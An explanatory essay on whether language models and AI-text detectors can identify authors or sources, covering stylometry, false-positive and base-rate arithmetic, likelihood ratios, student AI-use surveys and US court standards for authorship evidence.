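# Should language models be trusted to say who wrote a text or where it was copied from?

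## Four questions people put to language models about a text

Forensic stylometry measures writing style to produce evidence about who wrote a disputed text. Linguists and statisticians have used it since the 1960s on contested confessions, anonymous letters and unsigned political essays. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have been able to get an opinion much faster by pasting the text into a chatbot and asking. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word.

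Suppose a teacher finds an unsigned essay of about 800 words in her class's shared folder. She may want to know who wrote it, whether the pupil who wrote a certain in-class essay also wrote this one, whether a machine wrote it, or whether the writer copied it and from where. These four questions differ in their possible answers, in the facts that would settle them, and in whom a wrong answer would hurt.

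Asking who wrote the essay is authorship attribution, and the answer is a name. If only the 25 pupils in the class could open the folder, the teacher has a closed set, and a blind guess is right one time in 25. If anyone could have put the file there, the set is open. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the true author is always among the candidates. In an open set, a method also has to detect when no candidate fits. In criminal cases, the police have to establish that the list is complete, as the forensic linguist Grant (2022) points out in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*. The linguist can then give an opinion that is conditional on the list. The teacher has only her own assumption that the list is complete. If the author is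 someone outside the class, a method that must choose will still pick an innocent pupil.

Comparing the essay with the in-class essay is authorship verification, which means deciding whether two texts, or a text and a set of known writings, have the same author. Grant argues that this is structurally harder than picking from 25 names, even though the answer is only yes or no, because no principled threshold exists for how close in style two texts must be. The teacher's version is the hardest because a single sample has to represent everything the pupil writes. A false "same" harms the pupil if the teacher suspects her of writing an abusive essay, while a false "different" harms her if the teacher suspects that a ghostwriter wrote her homework.

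AI-text detection means deciding whether a machine wrote all or part of a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, treat the ideas and the prose separately, so there are more than two possible answers. A person may write up a machine's ideas in her own words, or a machine may polish her prose. Settling the question requires knowing how the text was produced, which the finished text may not show. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that a commercial detector had labelled human, Desai and colleagues could not establish which of those flags were mistakes. Such mistakes can harm writers who did all the work themselves.

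Source attribution, the copying question, means naming the earlier work that a passage, quotation or idea comes from. The source could be almost anything ever written, or there may be none. If the model names a source, the teacher can check it herself by finding the passage there and comparing the dates. Long identical wording is evidence of copying because, as Grant explains, two writers working independently are very unlikely to produce it. She can't check an answer of "no source" in the same way. Naming a false source can wrong a pupil who copied nothing or, if the passage was borrowed, its real author, who loses the credit.

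All of this assumes that the essay has one author. Grant, following earlier work by Love, splits authorship into precursory authorship (supplying the texts a writer draws on), executive authorship (putting the words together), revisionary authorship (editing) and declarative authorship (signing the result). If a pupil copies a paragraph from an encyclopedia, gets the outline from a chatbot, has her brother tidy the grammar and then signs the essay herself, "Who wrote it?" has no single true answer. On this view, attribution makes sense only where there is reason to think that one person wrote the text or a specified part of it.

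### Three kinds of tool

A language model can enter this work in three quite different ways, and evidence about one of them does not transfer to the others.

The most familiar approach is to ask a general chat model. In May 2026, amid speculation that a machine had written parts of a prize-winning story on its website, the literary magazine Granta showed the story to Anthropic's Claude. According to a statement by Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), the reply was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", and that a few passages were the strongest evidence against pure machine authorship. The reply, as she reported it, included no error rate. Desai and colleagues record that the author was later cleared of misconduct and the story won the overall prize. Based on tests with newer models, they nonetheless think Granta asked a few months too early rather than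 naively.

Those tests differed greatly from Granta's question. Desai and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. For the machine question, the model had to list its observations with quotations, explain its reasoning and estimate the machine's share of the prose and of the ideas, each from 0 to 1. The wording of the prompt affected the results. When the researchers asked for explanations, one model's accuracy at recognising human ideas inside machine prose rose by more than ten points. Results also depended on how the model was accessed. Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding application, but on only 14 through the bare programming interface. In one early run, the coding application quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had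 written. A chat session may therefore contain clues unrelated to the text, and a good result with a fixed prompt does not show that a teacher's own prompt will work as well.

A trained classifier performs only the task it was trained for. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a neural network trained to separate machine text from human text. It is built from the same kind of parts as a chat model, but it returns a label or a score instead of holding a conversation. It can't identify which pupil wrote an essay.

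The remaining kind is a statistical method that uses a language model's probabilities and never asks for its opinion. Given the start of a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Log-perplexity averages how improbable the tokens that actually follow turn out to be. For a text *s* of *L* tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

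A high value means that the text is surprising to the model. Human prose tends to surprise a model more than machine prose does, so low perplexity hints at a machine. The hint fails when the subject is odd. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, had ChatGPT write about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, and the result scored as more surprising than typical human text. Anyone who had seen the prompt would have expected a capybara, but a detector never sees the prompt. Their remedy is to divide by a baseline, the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a second, similar model:

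$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(s)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}(s)}$$

An unusual subject raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so the method correctly classified it as machine text.

Probabilities can also be evidence of which person wrote a text. Miralles-González and colleagues first have a model rewrite two texts in a neutral style. They then give the model the first neutral version with its original, as an example of restyling, followed by the second neutral version, and measure the probability it assigns to the second text's original wording. If the example makes that wording more probable, the two texts probably share a style. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) instead compares how probable a text is under a model of the suspect's grammar and under models of other people's grammar. The result is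 then calibrated to give a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did. Forensic scientists favour this form because it lets them report the strength of the evidence and leave the verdict to others.

### How a style becomes recognisable

Stylometry rests on the idea of the idiolect, a person's distinctive version of a language. Whether everyone has one is an open empirical question, though Grant notes that a case with two suspects requires only that those two differ. The classic markers are function words such as "of", "the" and "and", which vary little with topic and which writers mostly choose without thinking. Other methods count character n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive characters. In Grant's example, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the eleven-character run "it was the " (spaces included)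 occurs three times, or four if one ignores the capital letter at the start. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, describes Burrows's Delta as the average gap between two texts' rates of using common words, with each rate expressed in standard deviations from the norm.

A language model picks up these features without being taught them, by learning to predict text. Much of that text carries its author's name, such as a byline or a username, and the model can better predict what follows a name if it has learned how that person writes. It can then use the same association to infer the name from the writing. Desai and colleagues found a sign of this two-way link when they had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, giving it only each person's username and the name of the forum. The model recognised the target in at least one of its own imitations for 45% of the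 166 users it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 users it had neither rated as familiar nor identified.

So recognition depends heavily on exposure. Outsiders can't see the companies' training data, so Desai and colleagues used a substitute called familiarity. They gave the model a name and had it rate from 0 to 3 how well it knew the person. For anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 76% of the time when it rated that reviewer 3, and never when it rated the reviewer 0. A pupil who has published nothing would presumably be rated 0. The teacher can still paste in the in-class essay and ask for a comparison, but that tests a different ability. By contrast, every recent model has been trained on a lot of machine-written prose, which probably helps with the detection question.

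A chat model also uses any other clues in the text. When Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new story to Joyce Carol Oates, its explanation was based on the combination of syntax and subject matter. A stylometrist would try to exclude subject matter, since two people can easily write about the same thing.

### Counting the errors

For the machine question, a test's results fall into four cells.

| | The test flags the text | The test does not flag it |
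|---|---|---|
| A machine wrote it | True positive | False negative |
| A person wrote it | False positive | True negative |

The rates people quote from this table have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the test wrongly flags. When Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on 9,687 English documents of trusted human origin, it flagged one, a rate of 0.01%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of machine texts that the test catches. The same model caught 97% of fully machine-written documents and missed 3%, which is its false negative rate.

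A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged texts that a machine wrote. To calculate it with Bayes' rule, she needs the other two rates and the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all the texts she tested. Among the published rates, Hans and colleagues put the false positive rate first because wrongly labelling a person's work as a machine's often does the worst harm. They complain that summary scores on balanced test sets can hide this rate.

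The same table works for verification, with "same author" as the positive result. It doesn't work when the answer is a name, because one wrong name both misses the real author and accuses the wrong person. An accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the misses were wrong names and how many were refusals to guess. In the human-author tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 declined to name anyone for only 6.9% of documents, so most of its misses were wrong names. The prompt had told it to give its best answer even when unsure, which makes its stated confidence important. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. On public texts Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. Wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence made up 0.3% of its total.

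### Similarity, plagiarism and unauthorised AI use

Even a perfect score on any of these tests would not show whether the pupil did anything wrong. This is clearest with text matching. Turnitin sells software that compares student papers with web pages, journals and earlier student work, but says on its help page that the software does not check for plagiarism. It reports the percentage of matching text. An essay full of properly credited quotations can score high, while one bought from a ghostwriter may score close to zero. In its guide to these reports, Turnitin tells instructors to examine both the paper and the suspected sources before they decide anything.

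Plagiarism is taking words or ideas without credit, while unauthorised AI use is using AI in ways the rules do not allow. People easily confuse the two. Rausing's statement expressed concern that the judges had rewarded "AI plagiarism", although it identified no text that the author had copied. Definitions of AI text also vary. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count a human text as machine-written if a model has edited it at all, even in a set where the median edit changed 2% of the words, whereas Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing.

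Karr, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran commercial detectors on the abstracts of published papers. The detectors flagged 38 to 80% of abstracts that a model had only lightly refined, which many guidelines permit. They flagged fewer than 4% of machine rewrites that had been put through a "humanizer", a tool for disguising machine text. The rates would surely differ for school essays and other kinds of writing. Even so, the results count against any policy that treats a score as proof, because honest users of permitted help were more likely to be flagged than people who were hiding something.

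### How much weight an answer can carry

The least demanding use of an answer is as a lead to check. For example, a model suggests a source and the teacher looks it up. A fair number of errors is tolerable if the teacher really checks and the check could clear the pupil. The investigation of the Unabomber, whose bombs killed and maimed people in the United States, worked roughly this way. After Theodore Kaczynski's family recognised his themes and style in the published manifesto, the FBI compared it with his letters and, as Grant recounts, used the comparison to obtain a search warrant. Agents found bomb-making materials and more of his writing in his cabin. If they had found neither, the resemblance in style would have counted for much less. A lead can still harm an innocent person, who may have to undergo a search.

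A model's answer can also be used as one piece of evidence among several, if its strength is roughly known, ideally as a likelihood ratio, and it is independent of the other evidence. Two detectors trained on similar data may make the same mistake about the same essay, so their agreement adds less than it appears to. If a teacher tells a chatbot that she suspects a pupil and then asks for its view, it may just repeat her suspicion.

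The most serious use is to treat the tool's answer as the sole ground for a finding, such as when a school fails a pupil or a magazine withdraws a story. No later step will catch a mistake, so the error rate has to be very low, and somebody has to have measured it on texts and writers like the ones in dispute. Courts have their own requirements for such evidence. Karr and colleagues conclude that detector scores should not stand alone as evidence of misconduct. A pupil shown a matching source can point to her footnote, but one shown only a percentage has to prove how she wrote the essay, and she may have kept no drafts.

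## How error rates and base rates decide what a flag means

A detector's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are right, depends partly on how many of the essays it checks are machine-written. So if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human essays, a flagged essay is not necessarily 99% certain to be machine-written.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 10,000 essays. If a machine wrote 10% of them, the detector catches 850 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 written by people. Its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are right, is then 850 out of 940, or 90%. If a machine wrote only 2% of the essays, the same detector catches 170 of 200 and wrongly flags 98 of 9,800, so only 63% of its flags are right.

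With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

A flag's predictive value is the share of all essays that the detector flags correctly, divided by the share that it flags at all. When guilty essays are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the sensitivity. If 2% of the essays are guilty, perfect sensitivity would raise the predictive value only from 63% to 67%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 78%.

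| Guilty essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 850 | 90 | 90% |
| 1 in 50 | 1% | 170 | 98 | 63% |
| 1 in 50 | 4% | 170 | 392 | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 850 | about 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.01% | 170 | about 1 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 8 or 9 | about 1 | 89% |

Desai and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.01% for Gemini 4 Carbon. If that rate held in a school, the base-rate argument against detectors would lose most of its force, because a flagged essay would nearly always be machine-written, even where such essays were rare. The estimate rests on a single false flag, so the exact figure is uncertain. But even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.06%, 97% of flags would be correct if one essay in fifty were machine-written.

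A bigger worry is that the rate may not carry over to the teacher's own pupils. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers of English and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The rate also depends on what the school counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured errors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. With GPTZero, a commercial detector, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when the study counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepted verdicts of lower confidence. A school that quotes the strict rate but acts on these looser verdicts understates its false positive rate.

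### Forty essays by one honest student

A student may submit forty essays over a degree. If she writes all of them herself and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

At 0.01% it would be 0.4%. But independence is a strong assumption, and the evidence is against it.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes an experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, far worse than that of the best current tools. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, but if their errors had been independent at that average rate, they would have agreed on no more than about three. Something in those 18 essays set off every detector. The writers' small vocabulary is a good candidate,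 and it would carry over to their next essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording, the average rate fell to 11.6%.

Park and colleagues studied how style affects detector scores in a much larger collection, 135,389 manuscripts paired with versions that professional editors had revised. Each pair had the same author and content, but the scores differed, and heavier editing changed them more. The same edits raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others, so there is no single "suspicious" style that every student could learn to avoid.

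Suppose 1,000 honest students each write forty essays, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 400 essays. If the errors are independent, about 330 students get at least one flag and about 60 get two or more. But the errors could instead fall on only 20 students, with half of each student's essays flagged. The overall rate would still be 1%, but each of those 20 would have about twenty flags and would look like a habitual cheat to a dean reading the file.

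### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the general recipe for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and the formula for predictive value is a special case of it. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

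Here *E* is the evidence, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are rival hypotheses, such as "a machine wrote this" and "the pupil wrote this". The last fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before considering the evidence. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under *H*₁ than under *H*₂. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds. A likelihood ratio above 1 supports *H*₁, one below 1 supports *H*₂, and one of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

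The likelihood ratio of a detector's flag is the detector's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%, the ratio is 85. If 2% of essays should be flagged, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the posterior odds are 85 to 49, a 63% probability, as before. At the same sensitivity, the ratio falls to about 21 if the false positive rate is 4% and rises to 8,500 if it is 0.01%.

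The odds form also shows how little evidence a second flag can add. Suppose the detector flags two essays by the same student, and either a machine wrote both or she did. If errors were independent, the two flags together would have a ratio of 85 × 85, or 7,225. But suppose the false flags all fall on 20 students in 1,000, whose honest essays are each flagged half the time. An honest student then gets two flags out of two with a probability of 0.5% (a 2% chance of being one of the 20, times a half, times a half). The joint ratio is only about 145, so the second flag multiplies the odds by 1.7 instead of 85.

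For authorship, *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) describes the top of the ratio as similarity and the bottom as typicality. Two texts may share many habits, but if most people write that way, the ratio stays close to 1. The teacher who notices that the unsigned essay and the in-class essay both misuse apostrophes has found a similarity, but she still needs to know how many of her other pupils do the same.

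When many people could have written a text, even strong evidence may not identify the author. Suppose a comparison of style has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of a particular suspect, and 1,000 people are equally likely to have written the text. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 100 to 999 and the probability that the suspect wrote it is about 9%. About ten of the other 999 would fit as well as the true author does. In the teacher's class of 25, the same evidence would give 81%. To reach 95% with 1,000 candidates, the ratio would have to be about 19,000. Real candidates are rarely equally likely, and finding that the others fit badly would also raise the odds, but someone has to compare them first.

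For court cases, Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, assign the formula's likelihood ratio to the expert and its prior and posterior odds to the judge and jury. The expert can't calculate the posterior odds because they don't know what other evidence the court has heard. Britain's Forensic Science Regulator set October 2026 as the deadline for all the main forensic disciplines to use likelihood ratios.

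A chat model that answers "90% likely to be AI" has broken this rule. If the number is a probability at all, it is a posterior that depends on an unstated prior, which may have nothing to do with the class in question. Detector scores can cause similar confusion. In Schnell's example, an instructor gets the result "98% AI-generated", which might mean the probability that a machine generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing. The instructor can't use the score in Bayes' rule without knowing which of these it is.

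### The prosecutor's fallacy and R v Adams

Anyone who reads a 1% false positive rate as a 1% chance of innocence commits what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The fallacy confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. Aitken and Taroni illustrate it with an example that the statistician John Darroch gave to an Australian Royal Commission. A lone attacker in a town of 20,000 men has left a trace that shows he is a miner, and 200 of the men are miners. An innocent man has only about a 1% chance of being a miner. But 199 of the 200 miners are innocent, so without other evidence, a miner is 99.5% likely to be innocent.

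English judges have condemned the fallacy but refused to let juries work through the formula that shows why it is wrong. The leading case is *R v Adams*. Denis Adams was tried for rape based on a DNA match. The prosecution put the chance of a random match at 1 in 200 million, while the defence argued for 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million. The victim had not picked him out at an identity parade, her description did not fit him, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi.

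The defence had an expert teach the jury Bayes' rule so that they could weigh all of this. In the illustrative figures that Aitken and Taroni set out, the prior odds were 200,000 to 1 against guilt, the failed identification was nine times more probable if Adams was innocent, and the alibi was twice as probable. With a match probability of 1 in 20 million, the odds become about 5.6 to 1 in favour of guilt, or 85%. The prosecution's match probability would give 98%, and the defence's lowest figure 36%. The probability of guilt therefore depended heavily on the match probability, which the two sides disputed, so the calculation did not settle the case.

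The jury convicted. In April 1996 the Court of Appeal allowed Adams's appeal and called the theorem "not appropriate for use in jury trials". An Open University course points out that those remarks were obiter, meaning not part of what the court had to decide, because nobody had raised the point on appeal. A second jury, also taught the method, convicted him again. In 1997 the court dismissed his second appeal and called reliance on such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". It held that in such cases, unless there were special features, experts should not lead juries to put numbers on non-scientific evidence such as an alibi.

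Courts still allowed match probabilities. In July 1996, in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, which concerned a different Adams, the court explained the prosecutor's fallacy and suggested wording for judges to use instead. The judge could tell the jury that probably only four or five white men in the United Kingdom could have left the stain, that the defendant was one of them, and that the jury had to decide from the other evidence whether he left it. This wording applies Bayes' rule without the formula. The open-set example can be put the same way: about eleven of these 1,000 people would fit the style, and the suspect is one of them. A school panel would probably find that easier to use than a likelihood ratio, and it is much harder to misread than a percentage.

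### Which base rate?

The examples so far have assumed a base rate. Real base rates are hard to find, partly because surveys differ in what they count as AI use.

Most UK undergraduates now use generative AI to help with assessed work, but far fewer submit text it wrote. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom in December 2025. It found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier. The most common use was having a concept explained. A quarter had edited AI text and included it in assessed work, and 12% had included it directly, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

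Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* found in October 2025 that 57% of US college students used AI in their coursework at least weekly, although 42% said their school discouraged it and 11% said their school prohibited it. Other surveys find many more students who do not use AI. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that 32% of more than 6,000 students at seven British universities did not use AI for their studies at all. Question wording may explain some of the gap, since Stephenson and Armstrong gave students a list of specific uses to tick.

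Forbidden use is rarer, but nobody knows how rare. In the survey of seven universities, 5.2% of habitual users admitted to using AI mostly or always when they knew they were not permitted to. People have a reason to understate this, so Newton (2025) used a list experiment in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* One group of students said how many of six harmless statements were true of them, without saying which. Another group got the same list plus a statement about having cheated with AI in the past year. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who cheated, without any student having to admit it. The estimate was 21.9%, compared with 8.9% when Newton asked directly. The standard error was 6.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 35%.

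A larger study of more than 95,000 students at 20 American universities also asked indirectly. It found that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it, rising to 26% among daily users. Igor Chirikov, who discussed the study in an interview with Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley, calls the numbers conservative, because students had to recognise that their use was not allowed, and dated, because the data come from spring 2024. Asking students about other people doesn't settle the matter either, since *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) found that they reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. Presumably some students are hiding their own misuse, and some are probably also imagining misuse by their peers.

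These figures can't go straight into the formula, because they count students and the formula needs the share of essays. If 22% of students cheated, but each in only one essay out of ten, about 2% of essays would involve cheating. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) does give figures for submissions. Turnitin's detector scored 9.8% of those from British universities as more than 80% AI, compared with 10.2% in Australia and 19.4% in the United States. But these are rates of flags, including false ones, and UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) cautions that a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed.

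So a school can wrongly accuse a student even when the detector is right that a machine wrote the text. If machines wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 essays in the earlier example, 800 with permission and 200 without, the detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 940 essays. About 90% of those flags correctly identify machine writing, but only 170, or 18%, point to misconduct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% raises the share that point to misconduct to just 20%. A better detector can't raise it much further, because detecting machine writing doesn't show whether the rules allowed it. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 61% of respondents reported a course policy that banned AI for any purpose, and 61% reported one that required disclosure, so many must have encountered both. Karr and colleagues add that a single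 score doesn't distinguish a student who used a model to polish her own argument from one who had it write the whole draft.

The right base rate is therefore the share of forbidden use among similar essays written for the same course, under the same rules, and chosen for checking in the same way. If the teacher checks only essays she already suspects, the base rate is higher than for the whole class, provided her suspicions are better than chance. She can't then count the same suspicion again as support for the flag.

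### The reply that a flag only opens an inquiry

Turnitin switched on its AI detector in April 2023, claiming a false positive rate of 1%. That August, Vanderbilt University noted in *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so the detector could have wrongly labelled about 750 of them as AI-written. The university also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector worked, and it switched the tool off.

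The figure of 750 was a fair estimate of the harm, since nearly all of those papers predated ChatGPT. It does not give the chance that a particular flag is wrong, which also depends on how many of the papers are AI-written. If 2% had been AI-written and the detector had caught 85% of those, Vanderbilt would have had 1,275 correct flags and 735 false ones. At the 0.01% false positive rate in the best recent test, the 750 would fall to seven or eight. Vanderbilt's calculation dates from 2023, but the method still works with new numbers.

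The standard reply is that nobody is found guilty on a flag alone. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* says that Turnitin's tool "provides information, not an indictment", and Turnitin itself advised users to take its predictions with a big grain of salt. This is reasonable if the inquiry can find evidence that is independent of the flag and strong enough to change the outcome. If the probability of guilt after a flag is 63%, the school needs further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 11 to reach 95%. If the probability is 30%, the school needs a ratio of about 44.

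Of the checks Vanderbilt's guidance suggests, looking for invented sources is the most useful, because an honest writer seldom cites a book that doesn't exist. Even so, a pupil may have asked a chatbot for references and written every sentence herself, which is a different offence or none. Running the detector on the pupil's earlier work can also help, though the guidance doesn't mention it. If the detector also flags an essay she wrote by hand under supervision, her style probably explains the flag, and the case against her weakens considerably. A teacher's impression that the new essay is too good is much weaker evidence, since pupils improve.

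Talking to the student may produce an admission, but a denial is only weak evidence of innocence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a study in which more than half of the students who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Suppose every innocent student denies the charge and half of the guilty do. A denial then halves the odds of guilt, so a student whose probability of guilt was 63% is still at 46%. With a penalty at stake, more of the guilty would presumably deny it, making an honest denial even weaker evidence.

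A second detector is the easiest thing to add, but it may be nearly worthless, for the reason the TOEFL essays illustrate. If the essay has no sources to check, the school has none of the pupil's supervised writing and she kept no drafts, an inquiry has little besides the flag to go on. Calling the flag a starting point doesn't protect her in that case, because the panel will still base its decision on it.

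## What courts have required of authorship evidence

A school panel can largely decide what counts as proof, and when accused students sue, courts mostly consider whether the procedure was fair. In an American trial, a judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert. Judges developed their tests for human witnesses, but the same questions apply to a chat model that names an author.

### From Frye to Rule 702

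In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeal court in Washington refused to admit a blood-pressure test for lying, as Open Casebook's *Admissibility of forensic science and expert testimony* records. The resulting standard requires an expert's methods to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. According to Selznick's *Forensic Linguistics*, several states, including Illinois and New York, still use this standard. Its weakness is that it leaves the decision to the profession, so courts exclude accurate methods that are too new to be accepted and admit poor old ones that enough practitioners believe in.

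The Supreme Court replaced Frye in the federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Since then, judges have had to assess reliability themselves, and the Court gave them five things to consider:

1. Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so? A program that picks one author out of 25 can be run on essays whose authors are known. An expert's feeling that two letters "sound alike" is much harder to test.
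2. Have other specialists reviewed it, and has it been published?
3. What is its known or potential error rate? The Court set no maximum.
4. Do standards control how people use it, and do they keep to them?
5. Is it widely accepted in its field? This is the Frye test, reduced to one consideration among several.

Ainsworth and Juola (2019), in *Modern Forensic Authorship Analysis as a Model for Valid Forensic Science*, argue that testing and error rates are the factors that best guarantee reliability. This seems right, because an error rate measures how often a method is wrong, while publication and acceptance reflect what other people think of it.

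Courts then disagreed about whether Daubert covered experts who are not scientists. An accountant's error rate, for example, is hard to state. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert testimony, but may choose which of the Daubert factors to apply. The Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, where a judge might ask whether others in the field would recognise the tester's preparation as acceptable.

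This flexibility matters for authorship evidence. Selznick would apply the five factors to linguists who count features by computer, but classes the older stylistic approach, in which a trained reader looks for telling habits, as "other specialized knowledge". Stylistic experts would then face easier questions, such as whether they are properly trained and whether outsiders rely on the technique. On the second question, Selznick cites reliance by the police, but acknowledges that there seem to be no studies comparing stylistic linguists with lay people. Reliance by outsiders is weak evidence that a technique works. Several American courts admitted voiceprints, which are graphs of a speaker's voice, in the 1970s, but in 2003 a federal court in Texas applied the Daubert factors and found that the technique could not distinguish one person's varying speech from the speech of two people.

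Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has set the general standard for expert testimony since 2000. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the testimony must rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. An amendment in December 2023 added that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule was amended because many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight for the jury instead of conditions for admitting the testimony.

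### What juries have been allowed to hear

In practice, courts have applied the tests more loosely than their wording suggests. *Being Pragmatic About Forensic Linguistics* argues that courts often treat the Daubert factors "more as incantation than as actual requirements" and mostly examine closely whether the expert has been rigorous.

*United States v. Clifford*, a case about a mailed communication, involved an early attempt to use computational evidence. The trial judge, Simmons (1982), refused to let the linguist testify because the method was "insufficiently advanced". The appeal court reversed his decision the next year and allowed the jury to consider similarities between the disputed and known documents.

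The best-known compromise came in *United States v. Van Wyk*, where Bassler (2000) had to decide whether forensic stylistics was reliable enough for the government's witness, FBI agent James Fitzgerald, to testify that Roy Van Wyk had written a set of threatening letters. He let Fitzgerald point out similarities and differences between the letters and Van Wyk's known writing, and say how often he had seen a particular quirk, but did not let him say who wrote the letters. A federal court in Massachusetts had set the same limit on handwriting testimony a year earlier, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Hines*.

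The compromise prevents an expert from claiming too much, but it leaves jurors to draw the conclusion that the judge thought the expert couldn't justify. In Van Wyk, their only evidence of how common each shared habit was would be one agent's memory.

Later courts have mostly been more permissive. Selznick describes these outcomes:

| Case | Evidence offered | What the court allowed |
|---|---|---|
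| *New Jersey v. McGuire* (2011) | A stylistic linguist for the prosecution and a computational one for the defence, on an anonymous note in a murder case | Both could compare the note with the defendant's writing |
| *Fahlman v. Lagomarsino* (California, 2012) | A stylistic linguist in a dispute over a will | An opinion that the dead man had not written a crucial letter |
| *People v. Coleman* (Illinois, 2014) | Stylistic comparison for the prosecution | Similarities only, with a second linguist to point out differences |
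| *Dutcher v. Bold Films* (federal, 2019) | A stylistic linguist | Testimony without restrictions |
| *In re Masters* (California, 2019) | A linguist for a prisoner challenging his conviction | An opinion that he had more likely than not *not* written the incriminating documents |
| *Kleiman v. Wright* (federal, 2020) | A stylistic linguist | An opinion that the disputed and known documents probably shared an author |

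Both California courts allowed an opinion that ruled someone out. Treating exclusion differently from identification makes some sense, because an expert can exclude a person by showing that the person's habits differ from those in the text, while identifying the writer means excluding everyone else who could have written it. But two cases are too few to show that courts generally reason this way.

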